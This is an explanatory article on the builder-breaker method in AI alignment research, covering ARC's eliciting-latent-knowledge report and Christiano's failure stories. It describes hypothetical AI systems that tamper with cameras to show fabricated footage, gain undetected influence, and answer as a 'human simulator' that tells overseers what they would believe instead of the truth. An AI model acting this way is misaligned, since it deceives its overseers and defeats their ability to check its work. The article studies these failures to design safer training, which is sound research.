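# The builder–breaker method and lists of broken proposals in AI alignment research

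## The builder–breaker game and what counts as a counterexample

The builder–breaker method is a way of doing research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their designers intend. The builder proposes a training strategy, which is a choice of data, loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) and architecture that should produce a well-behaved model. The breaker describes a concrete case in which the same strategy would produce a badly behaved one. A single researcher can play both roles.

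The best-known use of the method comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) played a series of rounds on one problem and published the losing proposals with the counterexamples that defeated them. A prize contest in early 2022 added many more. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such lists help later researchers.

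In an invented round of the game, a company wants a model that translates letters from a language nobody on its staff can read. The builder proposes having staff rate the English and training the model to earn high ratings. The breaker answers that a model that writes smooth, believable letters unrelated to the originals would earn the same ratings as a faithful translator. So the builder adds a second model that translates the English back, and trains the pair to recover the original text.

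That rules out free invention, but the breaker has another case. The model translating into English could swap the names of two neighbouring villages, and the model translating back could swap them again. The round trip would reproduce the original word for word and the English would read well, but every letter about one village would be about the other in English. The builder may object that somebody would notice, perhaps because only one of the villages has a railway station. The breaker then has to say more about the villages or drop the case.

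### The rules of a round

ARC's problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that its human evaluators cannot see. The running example in ARC's report is a vault containing a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and an added part, the reporter, answers questions about what the predictor knows. The danger is that the predictor predicts a thief will tamper with the camera, but the reporter says the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues set out each round in five steps.

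1. The builder proposes a training strategy. In the report's first round, this is to train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence, in the hope that it stays honest on harder ones.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a simplified hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. In the first round, the predictor and the humans reason about the vault in different concepts.
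3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world. ARC calls it the direct translator: it maps the predictor's knowledge into human concepts.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. ARC calls this one the human simulator: it says what a human who saw the video would believe.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. That can mean asking for more detail and then pointing to an inconsistency, or arguing that the strategy would find the wanted reporter after all.

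The counterexample consists of the test case and the bad reporter. If the builder's defence succeeds, play returns to step 2 and the breaker looks for a new case. If it fails, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, according to a footnote, the builder often gets another try at step 3 before play returns to step 1, and may revise the desired reporter using ideas from the breaker's bad one.

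In practice, the game is also less exact than the list suggests. A round usually starts with a loose idea, such as labelling only the data that people feel sure about. The idea could develop into many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder starts to fill in details only when that proves hard, and those details give the breaker something definite to attack.

How much step 5 protects the builder depends on who has the burden of proof. One of the report's later counterexamples assumes that ordinary training can discover things about the world that humans, even with AI help, could not learn with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of humans can learn anything that such training can. But they do not see how a builder could show that a breaker is wrong if the breaker answers "no" each time someone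 asks whether humans could learn the thing in a particular way. Such a breaker can hold out for a long time without offering much evidence.

### What the breaker has to show

To win in the ELK setting, the breaker must argue that the model gave a bad answer even though it knew a better one. Christiano and colleagues divide this into three requirements.

The model has to understand the question. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this condition as met if the model can predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case that clarifies the words. A model that can predict how humans talk about diamonds and rooms should therefore understand "Is the diamond still in the room?"

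The answer in a counterexample has to be unambiguously wrong, so the question usually has to be about something concrete. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running away with the real one is clearly robbery. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not such a clear case, so it would make a weak counterexample. ARC would also reject a counterexample in which the AI thinks in terms of viruses, its overseers believe that bad air ("miasma") causes flu, and the dispute is over whether miasma was present at a party, because the human concept of miasma is too vague to determine the right answer.

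The model also has to know that its answer is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't formally define knowledge but relies on signs of it. The clearest sign is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. An appendix adds others, including that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the model predicts better because of it. A predictor that forecasts a perfect picture of the diamond *because* it has inferred that a thief will leave a convincing fake easily meets this standard. A builder can still argue that a model showing every sign did not really know, and people then have to use their own judgement.

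In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, Ramana Kumar doubted that the diamond's presence could be unambiguous if no set of observations would let a human settle it. ARC replied that one can construct toy universes in which the diamond plainly did or did not stay put, yet no sequence of human actions would reveal which. It added that the definitions work better for judging a particular counterexample than as formal definitions, and conceded that existing counterexamples might have problems it had not recognised. This defence is reasonable as long as the cases are clear, and in 2021 they were, because the human simulator gets simple factual questions flatly wrong.

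### A story that could be made more precise

In mathematics a counterexample is a fully specified object. For example, 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, and nobody can defend the claim by saying that 9 is an unlikely number. An ELK counterexample works similarly, because it answers a claim of the form "this strategy works whatever the model turns out to learn". But it is a story about a world and a model, and nobody can write such a story out in full. The breaker specifies only the details that affect whether the strategy works and leaves out others, such as who is president.

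Christiano and colleagues keep this from being mere storytelling with the rule that "it should always be possible to get more precise if needed". They compare this to how a mathematician leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalise it. If every attempt to make a vague counterexample precise fails, they take that as a sign that their intuitions went further than they could justify.

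An entry in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a short follow-up post from the Alignment Research Center, shows how few details a counterexample needs. The proposed strategy is to ask a second AI for an experiment that would expose tampering with the sensors, and to distrust any situation that a short experiment can make look suspicious. An experiment might also fake signs of tampering in an untouched room, but the builder hopes that faking takes longer than exposing. The counterexample is one line of arithmetic, which supposes that an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering leaves behind something that takes *N* steps to undo and reveal. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps reveal it, and the strategy works. After 2,100 steps, revealing it takes 200, while faking similar evidence in an untouched room takes little more than 100, so the heavily corrupted room looks safer than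 the untouched one.

The post claims only that such failures are possible and does not suggest that real tampering follows this formula. It treats the probability of such failures as a separate question and puts the burden on the builder to prove that they cannot happen.

An observed failure is a different kind of evidence from a counterexample. If someone trains a reporter and it gives answers that the model "knows" to be false, then at least one real model behaves this way, and repeated runs would give a failure rate, which a counterexample does not provide. In the report's first round, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the training data equally well, and ARC says only that it is not obvious which of them training would find. That uncertainty is enough for the breaker to win. But observed failures come from models that someone has already trained, and ARC was worried about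 models that do not exist yet, which a counterexample can cover.

An obvious objection is that the stories are too simple. Throughout most of the report, both the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams used to compute probabilities, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Christiano and colleagues grant that no real model will be so neat. But they argue that a realistic model would probably do something like this some of the time, and that it would be strange for a strategy to succeed on messy models and fail on this simple one. They also suspect that messiness, if anything, makes honest reporting harder to train. Their argument that such a result would be strange seems sound, unless a strategy somehow works because the model is messy. Their suspicion about training is only a guess, but experiments could test it.

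### Why a single bad case is enough

ARC holds strategies to a worst-case standard, rejecting any that fails in even one plausible test case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this strict rule partly on grounds of safety. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after those systems pass human level in the areas that matter. Researchers may find this failure hard to study in advance, may get no clear warning of it, and, if progress is fast, may have no time to find a replacement. ARC therefore wants strategies that work however far developers scale their models and whatever the models learn.

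Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from advanced AI, raised an earlier version of this concern in *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which he wrote for Arbital in 2015. The piece starts from AI systems that behave well until they cross some threshold of ability and then behave worse. Some of these systems form no bad intention beforehand, so even a clear view of their earlier reasoning would not help. Christiano and colleagues cite the piece as related, but they care more about the day-to-day process of research than the philosophy behind it, admit stranger counterexamples, and do not claim that anyone *must* work this way to align powerful AI.

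They also defend the method for its speed, since a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. Simple imagined worlds are easy to reason about and let researchers work on problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to exhibit. Many machine-learning researchers had told the authors that alignment theory lacks good feedback, and the authors largely agreed. They wanted the game to fill the role that proof plays in mathematics and experiment plays in the empirical sciences.

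The safety argument is a good reason to look for a strategy that works in the worst case, but a weaker reason to drop one that works in most cases, because there may be no worst-case solution. Christiano put the chance that one exists for ELK at perhaps 50%.

ARC would have counted either of two results as success. One was a strategy that appeared to work on paper, meaning that the authors had tried hard to break it and could not, so practical testing could begin. The other was a test case that defeated every strategy they could think of and undermined the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Neither result would be a proof. ARC had achieved neither by the end of 2021, and the authors thought that nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

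### Catalogues, and two claims about them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published lists of proposals, each paired with the counterexample that defeats it. The ELK report presents its list as a long argument, in which each new proposal is meant to repair the last. The follow-up post has a plainer format, with each "strategy" followed by a "worry". After the contest, ARC's *ELK prize results* grouped the entries by the counterexamples they faced.

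People who favour catalogues claim that these lists save later researchers effort. ARC found that most of the contest submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how much the submissions would converge. johnswentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. If newcomers keep arriving at the same proposals, a list of what goes wrong with each should let them start further along. But the contest is imperfect evidence for this, because entrants were responding to ARC's own report, which may have caused some of the convergence.

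The opposing claim is that catalogues make researchers discard workable ideas. A commenter on johnswentworth's post, moridinamael, worried that people drop an idea when nobody can promise that it will succeed, even if nobody has shown that it must fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, the field is left with a stock of underdeveloped ones. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the same worry using the history of science, where progress often came through flawed ideas that someone later corrected.

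Under ARC's rules, an entry in a catalogue of broken proposals means that somebody can describe a plausible world in which the strategy fails. A hurried reader may wrongly conclude that the strategy does not work, but Christiano and colleagues thought that a "best guess" practical approach to ELK would use many of the ideas they had just broken.

Later work supports the first claim if researchers started from a listed counterexample and reached a result sooner than they otherwise would have. It supports the second if a strategy that a catalogue marks as broken was neglected for years and then worked on real models. The neglect is the hard part to establish, because researchers seldom write up projects they decided against.

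## Proposals and failure stories before the ELK report, 2016–2021

Paul Christiano spent several years trying to break his own proposals before ARC published the ELK report, which he wrote with two co-authors. In 2017 he finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data. He then worked on alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Daniel Filan's introduction of him on the podcast AXRP.

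Christiano's main proposal in those years was iterated amplification. In slides from January 2017, he sketched an early version in which an expert trains a weak AI agent, works with it and thinks for longer to find better decisions, and then repeats the process (Christiano, 2017). He also listed unsolved problems.

In 2018 he paid other people to add to the list. His *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He most wanted critics to raise a problem, try the natural repairs and show that they all fail. Critics could make strange assumptions, because he hoped for a solution that would work even under extremely pessimistic ones. Half the money went to Wei Dai, for a post and discussion about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) in small pieces.

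Around the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could see no single concrete version of the scheme that worked. Christiano's replies would answer one objection but, in Yudkowsky's view, make other difficulties worse. Breakers have trouble with proposals that can change like this, and the method Christiano later described addresses the problem by making the builder fill in details.

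Christiano (2021) set out that method in *My research methodology*, published in March. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in such an AI. He also wanted it to be competitive, meaning that it would cost little more than training the same system without it. He played both builder and breaker, and gave three examples from his own work.

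### Human feedback

In the simplest proposal, a model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate the futures in them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. In use, the system searches for a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

In the failure story, the predictive model represents the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model can easily predict but that no human could spot in a video. The system could use that influence to take over the cameras and show fabricated footage. This footage can look better than anything the system could really achieve, so the search picks the plan that produces it.

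Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. Under a worst-case standard, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew about the world. He looked for contradictions by adding detail. The plan might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or the system might be designing a computing cluster and corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

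A commenter tested the story by making the overseers stupider instead of the AI smarter. In this version, goblins train a robot with human intelligence to assemble furniture, and reward it for the amount of finished furniture they see. Because the goblins lose track of anything that leaves their sight for a few minutes, the robot switches off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door, and collects the reward. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic. Readers can see what the goblins miss, which makes the gap in understanding easy to accept.

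### Iterated amplification

Amplification is meant to close that gap by giving the raters AI assistants, which might point out consequences of a plan that the raters missed. As the assistants improve, the people they help can train better ones. Christiano put several other schemes in the same family, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

All of them need some way to split a hard judgement into pieces that assistants can handle. In the failure story, the AI has knowledge that nobody can split up. It is trained on an enormous amount of video, and training searches through many possible models of the physical world until it finds one that predicts well. This model also predicts off-screen events, such as what code is running on a computer. The search takes far more computation than the finished AI can use to answer a question, and it produces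 too many intermediate results to store in the AI's weights. An assistant therefore can't retrace the search or explain why the model should be trusted.

The developers then have two bad options. If they refuse to use the model, they lose economically valuable predictions that have no close substitute, and competitors who use it pull ahead. If they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers that nobody can observe hack the cameras, and amplification gives the developers no way to detect this.

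The story comes from an earlier post, Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020), which starts with a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say. The developers can check those predictions. The model may also contain a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but they can't check that. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable things would report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. He compares relying only on accessible information to running a company entirely on tests of easily measured quantities, which would use up its customers' goodwill and let its code deteriorate.

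Simply training the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts runs into trouble. Suppose the developers write a loss function *L*(*x*, *y*) that scores answer *y* to question *x*. It penalises wrong answers where they can check, and implausible or inconsistent answers where they can't. An honest model would translate its picture of Alice's mind into words. Another policy, which Christiano labels BAD, is

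BAD(*x*) = the answer *y* that makes *L*(*x*, *y*) as small as possible.

BAD gives the answer that would most please its trainers. If the model understands its training process well, BAD gets a loss at least as low as the honest policy's, and a lower one whenever the truth looks slightly wrong to people. BAD may also be simpler, because it doesn't need a way to put Alice's thoughts into words. The human simulator in the ELK report closely resembles BAD.

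The case against amplification is weaker than the case against raw human feedback because it depends on the claim that there is no cleverer way to divide the work, which is hard to establish. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano said it was not "super obvious" that amplification could not handle this kind of learning, and that nobody had yet written up very clean arguments.

### Imitative generalization and a story that needed repair

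Imitative generalization changes what training searches for. Ordinary training looks for any model that predicts the data, including ones no human could read. Imitative generalization looks for a description of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, and that lets those people predict the data themselves. If it works, they can use the same description to tell whether someone has hacked a camera. One simple way to write the goal is to choose the description *z* that maximises

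log P(*z*) + log P(data | *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the description before seeing the data, and the second measures how well they predict the data using the description.

In Christiano's failure story, the best description is about atoms. It predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people are made of, and it predicts the video by reading bits off a simulated computer. It doesn't specify which atoms make up a person or a camera. If somebody adds the sentence "this group of atoms is the camera cable, and a thief has cut it", the first term falls because the longer description is slightly less probable in advance, and the second term doesn't rise because the description already predicted every pixel. The search therefore leaves the sentence out, and people get a description that predicts the video perfectly but omits the thief.

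One commenter asked why people would not notice that they couldn't answer the questions they cared about, and send the AI back to search again. They could, but they would need a way to score the new sentences. Neither true nor false sentences about the cable improve the prediction of the video, so people could only choose between them by how plausible they sound, which brings back the problem with BAD.

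Christiano then found that the story was impossible, because the AI's computer is part of the world that the AI is predicting. A complete simulation of that world's atoms would have to include the computer running it, and no computer can simulate itself in full detail. He called this a reason for "a temporary sigh of relief".

He then repaired the story. The AI has to reason about some parts of the world in rough, high-level terms, but the rest of its model could work at a lower level than humans are used to, or in concepts that are simple but alien. A sentence linking those concepts to cameras and thieves would still lower the first term without raising the second. After more thought, he judged that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

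The repair made the story vaguer and harder to refute, because it replaced "atoms", a definite claim about what the AI has learned, with "alien concepts". But the argument never depended on atoms, only on a description that predicts well in unfamiliar terms and a score that doesn't reward explaining those terms. Checking the story showed which details mattered, and a builder who wants to defeat it now knows to change the score.

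### What to do when stuck

*My research methodology* also includes advice on what to do next, depending on the state of play.

| State of play | Next move |
|---|---|
| A whole class of methods has no known failure story | Look for a story that defeats the entire class |
| No story comes to mind | Specify the method in more detail, which usually makes failures easier to find |
| A precise method still has no failure story | Implement it and see how it works in practice |
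| Every known method seems to fail | Study the failure stories and design a method that handles them |
| No new method comes to mind | Add detail to the stories and look for contradictions, or add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out |
| There are many stories and still no new method | Combine the stories into an account of why alignment may be impossible |

Christiano counts the last outcome as a kind of success, as ARC later did. His example of an added assumption is the "strategy-stealing" assumption, which holds roughly that humans could use aligned AI to carry out any strategy for gaining influence about as effectively as an unaligned AI could.

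A commenter compared the process to counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique from programming-language research for finding an *x* such that some property P(*x*, *y*) holds for every *y*. In alignment, *x* is a training strategy, *y* is a plausible world, and P means that the strategy is safe in that world. Checking every *y* at once is hard, so the procedure keeps a short list *Y* of known counterexamples. It finds an *x* that works for everything in *Y*, searches for a new *y* that breaks it, adds that *y* to the list, and repeats.

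In this picture, the useful part of a catalogue is its list of counterexamples. A researcher can check a new proposal against old cases before inventing new ones, without having to remember which proposals failed. In program synthesis a computer can check whether each counterexample is genuine, but in alignment people decide, and a mistaken counterexample would keep ruling out good strategies until somebody rechecked it. That makes Christiano's advice to look for contradictions in old stories especially important.

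### The odds and two objections

Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure story. He based his optimism on what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that problems in theoretical computer science and mathematics surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one, though he admitted that the alignment problem is much less precisely stated. Another was that egregious misalignment seemed strange enough that good design ought to prevent it. A commenter objected that such misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Christiano answered with the example of a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes the computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. Carelessly written software may well allow this, but he expected well-written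 software to prevent it. The comparison explains his intuition but gives little evidence for it, since people already know a good deal about writing secure software and nobody has yet built an aligned superhuman AI.

Some readers objected that no neural network will simulate physics or deduce conclusions from a neat set of axioms. Christiano's reply resembles the ELK report's later defence of Bayes nets, but also argues that a large, messy model is more likely than a simple one to have *some* part with a desirable property, such as a few neurons that people can understand. It is less likely to have that property in *every* part, which worst-case safety would seem to require. He also hadn't seen any alignment scheme that depended on models being complicated. If he found one that worked on simple models and failed on complicated ones, he would move on to the complicated ones.

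He largely agreed with the other objection, that alignment needs experiments. Even a successful theory would leave quantities that only experiments can measure, and it matters a great deal whether an aligned version of a system costs 1.01 or 101 times as much to train. He expected practical work eventually to exceed theoretical work by orders of magnitude, and wanted both to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no major theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He argued for beginning on paper because it was faster, and the ELK report would later make the same argument.

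### The precedent in cryptography

When Christiano was asked whether any field had worked this way successfully, he pointed to the early years of modern cryptography. Researchers began with stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. His main example was semantic security, a definition that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the early 1980s. Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted message does not usefully help an eavesdropper with realistic computing power work out anything about its contents.

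Cryptographers needed such a definition because an eavesdropper can sometimes learn a message without breaking the code. Suppose a public-key scheme always encrypts the same message the same way, and Alice sends either "yes" or "no". Anyone can encrypt with the public key, so an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches Alice's message. A definition that required only that she be unable to decrypt messages would miss this attack. Semantic security rules it out, along with other leaks that nobody has described yet.

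Christiano conceded that most of theoretical computer science moves quickly past informal stories. He blamed this partly on academic taste. He also noted that very few people had tried his approach to alignment, so the field may not have gone unusually long without finding its definitions. He granted that a theorist can write out a graph in full but can't do the same for a story about the world. He thought this was usually a difference of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole graph.

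The precedent from cryptography shows that informal stories can lead to good definitions, but it gives little reason to expect that they will in alignment. Once cryptographers had a definition, they could prove, under certain mathematical assumptions, that a scheme resists every attack the definition covers, including attacks nobody has imagined. In 2021, Christiano was still judging proposals by whether anyone could think of a way they would fail.

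Wei Dai, the main winner of the 2018 prize, said the comparison with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Christiano wasn't sure, but his impression was that theorists could usually describe possible attacks on practical systems, and that the people building those systems often didn't prioritize security. After a quick look at one paper, he guessed that SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, had some important weakness that people already knew about but that its security proof didn't cover. If he was right, even a mature field with formal proofs still needs people to invent stories about attacks.

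### How strong a story has to be

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but asked how Christiano decided that a failure story was strong enough to warrant looking for a new algorithm. Critics had said early on that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah saw *Inaccessible Information* as mostly a clearer and more general statement of that objection, and he wanted to know what had changed.

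Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar. He doubted that amplification had ever been free of failure stories. He remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He attributed the delay partly to his move into applied work and partly to not yet having a clear idea of what a system had to do to be safe, which he developed only after working through many examples.

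The translation objection existed for about four years before Christiano published the more general version in 2020. A catalogue of broken proposals might have shortened that time, but he already knew the objection and needed other work to see how much it mattered, so a short entry might not have changed his mind.

Shah also worried that a low bar for failure stories would let the breaker win every time. For any algorithm, he could say that its designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that fails there, and the circumstance then arises. Christiano wanted to know what the rule was and why it would lead the model to kill people. He would ask for more detail wherever the story seemed doubtful, but only a limited number of times before accepting it as plausible. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's judgement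 about when to stop, and so could not use the method himself, though he meant this as a comment on his abilities, not on the method.

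## The ELK report, December 2021: better training data

Shah found it hard to know when a failure story was good enough. The ELK report made this easier to judge by setting every round in the same imaginary diamond vault, which Christiano and colleagues called the SmartVault. Its many sensors and moving parts can combine in so many ways that its owner doesn't know how to operate it and can only watch the room through a camera.

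An AI therefore runs the vault, using the human-feedback scheme that Christiano had already examined. It searches for the action sequences whose predicted video people would rate most highly. The owner can follow some of these sequences but not most. A sequence that nobody can follow might swap the diamond for a fake and still get a top rating.

More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them. Extra cameras could stop helping once the AI's plans became sophisticated enough, and adding them would put the owner in an arms race with the vault's own security system. People could also refuse to build such systems, but somebody would have a strong incentive to build one if they turned out to be very effective.

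ARC's alternative was to ask the AI questions. The predictor must take the thief into account to forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft. If the owner could get at that information, they could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject any plan for which the answer was no. Ajeya Cotra explained in the comments on ARC's announcement of the report that the owner only has to understand that the diamond is gone, even though the thief's methods could be far beyond human understanding.

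The reporter, which answers these questions, is a second output attached to the predictor and shares the part of the network that infers what is happening. The predictor's forecasts can be checked against later camera footage, but somebody has to supply the right answers to train the reporter.

### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's first round used only questions that people can answer with confidence. Christiano and colleagues imagined putting a weak AI in charge of the vault during data collection, so that people could understand everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI might sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone would notice. ARC initially found it plausible that the reporter would stay honest under a stronger AI, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and the reporter's most natural way to answer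 may be to translate that understanding into words.

To find a case where this fails, the breaker has to say how the predictor works inside, and in the report's test case it uses a Bayes net. The variables in a Bayes net are called nodes. A tiny net might have a node for "a thief enters tonight" and an arrow from it to "the alarm sounds". Suppose a thief enters on 1 night in 100, and the alarm sounds on 90% of nights with a thief and 1% of nights without. If the alarm sounds, the chance that there is a thief is

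(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48.

Inference means working out the probable values of some nodes from the known values of others, as in this calculation. The predictor's net is enormous, and its nodes might stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a thief. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. If it predicts a diamond on screen *because* a thief will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in the inferred values.

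In this test case, the people who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different nodes. They see the whole video and the actions, infer everything else, and answer each question from the nodes it concerns.

The direct translator converts values in the predictor's net into values in the human net. For example, the predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which of the human net's values covers it, regardless of what the camera shows.

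The human simulator takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor. It puts these into a copy of the human net, does the inference a person would do, and gives the answer a person would give.

As long as the weak AI is in charge, people are always right about what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same loss. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the choice between them to a coin flip. The reporters give different answers only after training, when a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people.

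Labelling mistakes would make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces each mistake while the direct translator is penalised for answering truthfully. Yudkowsky had expected this to be a serious problem for sufficiently powerful AI. ARC mostly set it aside because it saw several promising ways to reduce such errors. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong, and the trainers could recheck the few labels with the most influence on the result. Training on a billion labels without a single mistake would require an error rate of about one in a billion. ARC thought this might be achievable with enough care, though perhaps too expensive to do for every label. Assuming perfect labels makes the builder's task easier, so a counterexample that still works under that assumption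 is stronger.

### A hundred ways into the camera

The human simulator would make mistakes if the labels came from somebody who knew more than the people watching. So the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault by hand and try to fool other people who see the video and the actions. The operator, who knows what really happened, then supplies the labels.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited any of them, and concludes that the camera is working, but the operator has labeled it as hacked.

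A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer here and gets a higher loss. If the observer's three ideas were picked at random from the hundred, they would include number 9 only 3% of the time, so this reporter would fail on almost every such trick. The direct translator finds the hack in the predictor's net and matches the label. The original counterexample therefore fails with the new data.

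The breaker responds by proposing a more thorough bad reporter. The observer's net has everything needed to understand vulnerability 9. The observer didn't think of the hack, but would have recognised it if the operator had explained it. So a bad reporter could do the best inference it can in the human net, checking the video and the actions for signs of all hundred vulnerabilities. It would find number 9 and match the label, even though it still works only from what people could in principle have inferred.

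The builder might try to catch this reporter with more obscure tricks. Suppose the operator hacks the camera to show a diamond and then removes the real one. If the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on camera, it must have found the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches equally well can find it too. If the predictor misses the hack, it will forecast an empty pedestal, and the direct translator will also get the question wrong because it has no knowledge of the hack to translate. The following table compares the three reporters.

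| Case | Simulates the observer | Best inference in the human net | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: operator uses vulnerability 9 and the predictor spots it | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Training: operator uses a trick that the predictor misses | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Later: AI tampers using physics unknown to people | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The operator's labels penalise the reporter in the first column but can't distinguish between the other two. These two differ only in the last row, where the AI exploits some fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to any human. This attack isn't among the hundred vulnerabilities, so checking all of them doesn't reveal it.

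A human operator would be very unlikely to stumble on such an attack, but the thorough reporter might still answer as an operator who had done so without realising it, because its training included nothing so improbable. Christiano and colleagues grant that luck isn't the most likely explanation for those actions. They also point out that a more likely explanation could be worse, for example that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

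### Teaching people what the AI knows

The attack works because people don't know enough physics, so the builder tries to teach them. People extend their picture of the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate or iterated amplification, could help people do this much faster. An operator who had learned the new physics could use it to stage tricks and label them correctly. A reporter restricted to the original human net would then get those cases wrong.

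The ELK report assumes that the assistants are honest and do science as well as they can. Its authors doubt that this is easy to achieve. But Christiano had already spent time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he now thought the most severe difficulties were those that remained even if everything else went well.

The breaker's case depends on a difference between science and gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by making many small adjustments to its weights. There is no particular reason why the same knowledge should be equally hard to acquire by both methods. The report's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might predict shapes very well, but training a model that could also explain *why* a particular protein folds as it does might take far more compute.

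The extra resources matter because ARC wanted a competitive method, which limits how much people and their assistants can use to improve their understanding. A bad reporter can then do its best inference in the Bayes net that represents the best understanding they reach within that limit. It matches every label but misses any tampering that depends on something outside that understanding.

The human simulator had become much more capable by this point. In its write-up of the 2022 prize contest, the Alignment Research Center explained that it meant a model that imitates the limit of a long process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. It conceded that such a model might be too slow or too complex for training to prefer, or might give the right answer to every question, but it wanted the builder to argue for one of these possibilities. That follows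 the rules of the game, but it leaves this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones. It is easy to believe that a model could learn to imitate one observer, but harder to be sure that it could efficiently imitate the endpoint of a whole research programme and still be wrong about a diamond.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people could use it to improve their own understanding, an approach called imitative generalization that Christiano had examined earlier in 2021. In the vault example, it searches for the change to the human Bayes net that most improves people's predictions of the video. Christiano and colleagues give this search as much computation as training the vault's AI would have used. If the search works, slow science no longer leaves people behind the AI, and the operator can use the improved net to stage tricks that defeat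 the previous bad reporter.

The builder hopes that the search will add some facts about transistors and leave the "diamond" and "robber" nodes unchanged. But the net that predicts best may not contain those nodes. People could use it to predict the video perfectly without knowing how to label anything except the video. The search might also keep a node's name but change its meaning. ARC thought this would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed, because people would then confidently label a node that no longer referred to diamonds.

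This is an ontology mismatch (an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to represent the world). Christiano's earlier story about a description written in atoms was one example. A mismatch like this makes the strategy fail even if the search works perfectly.

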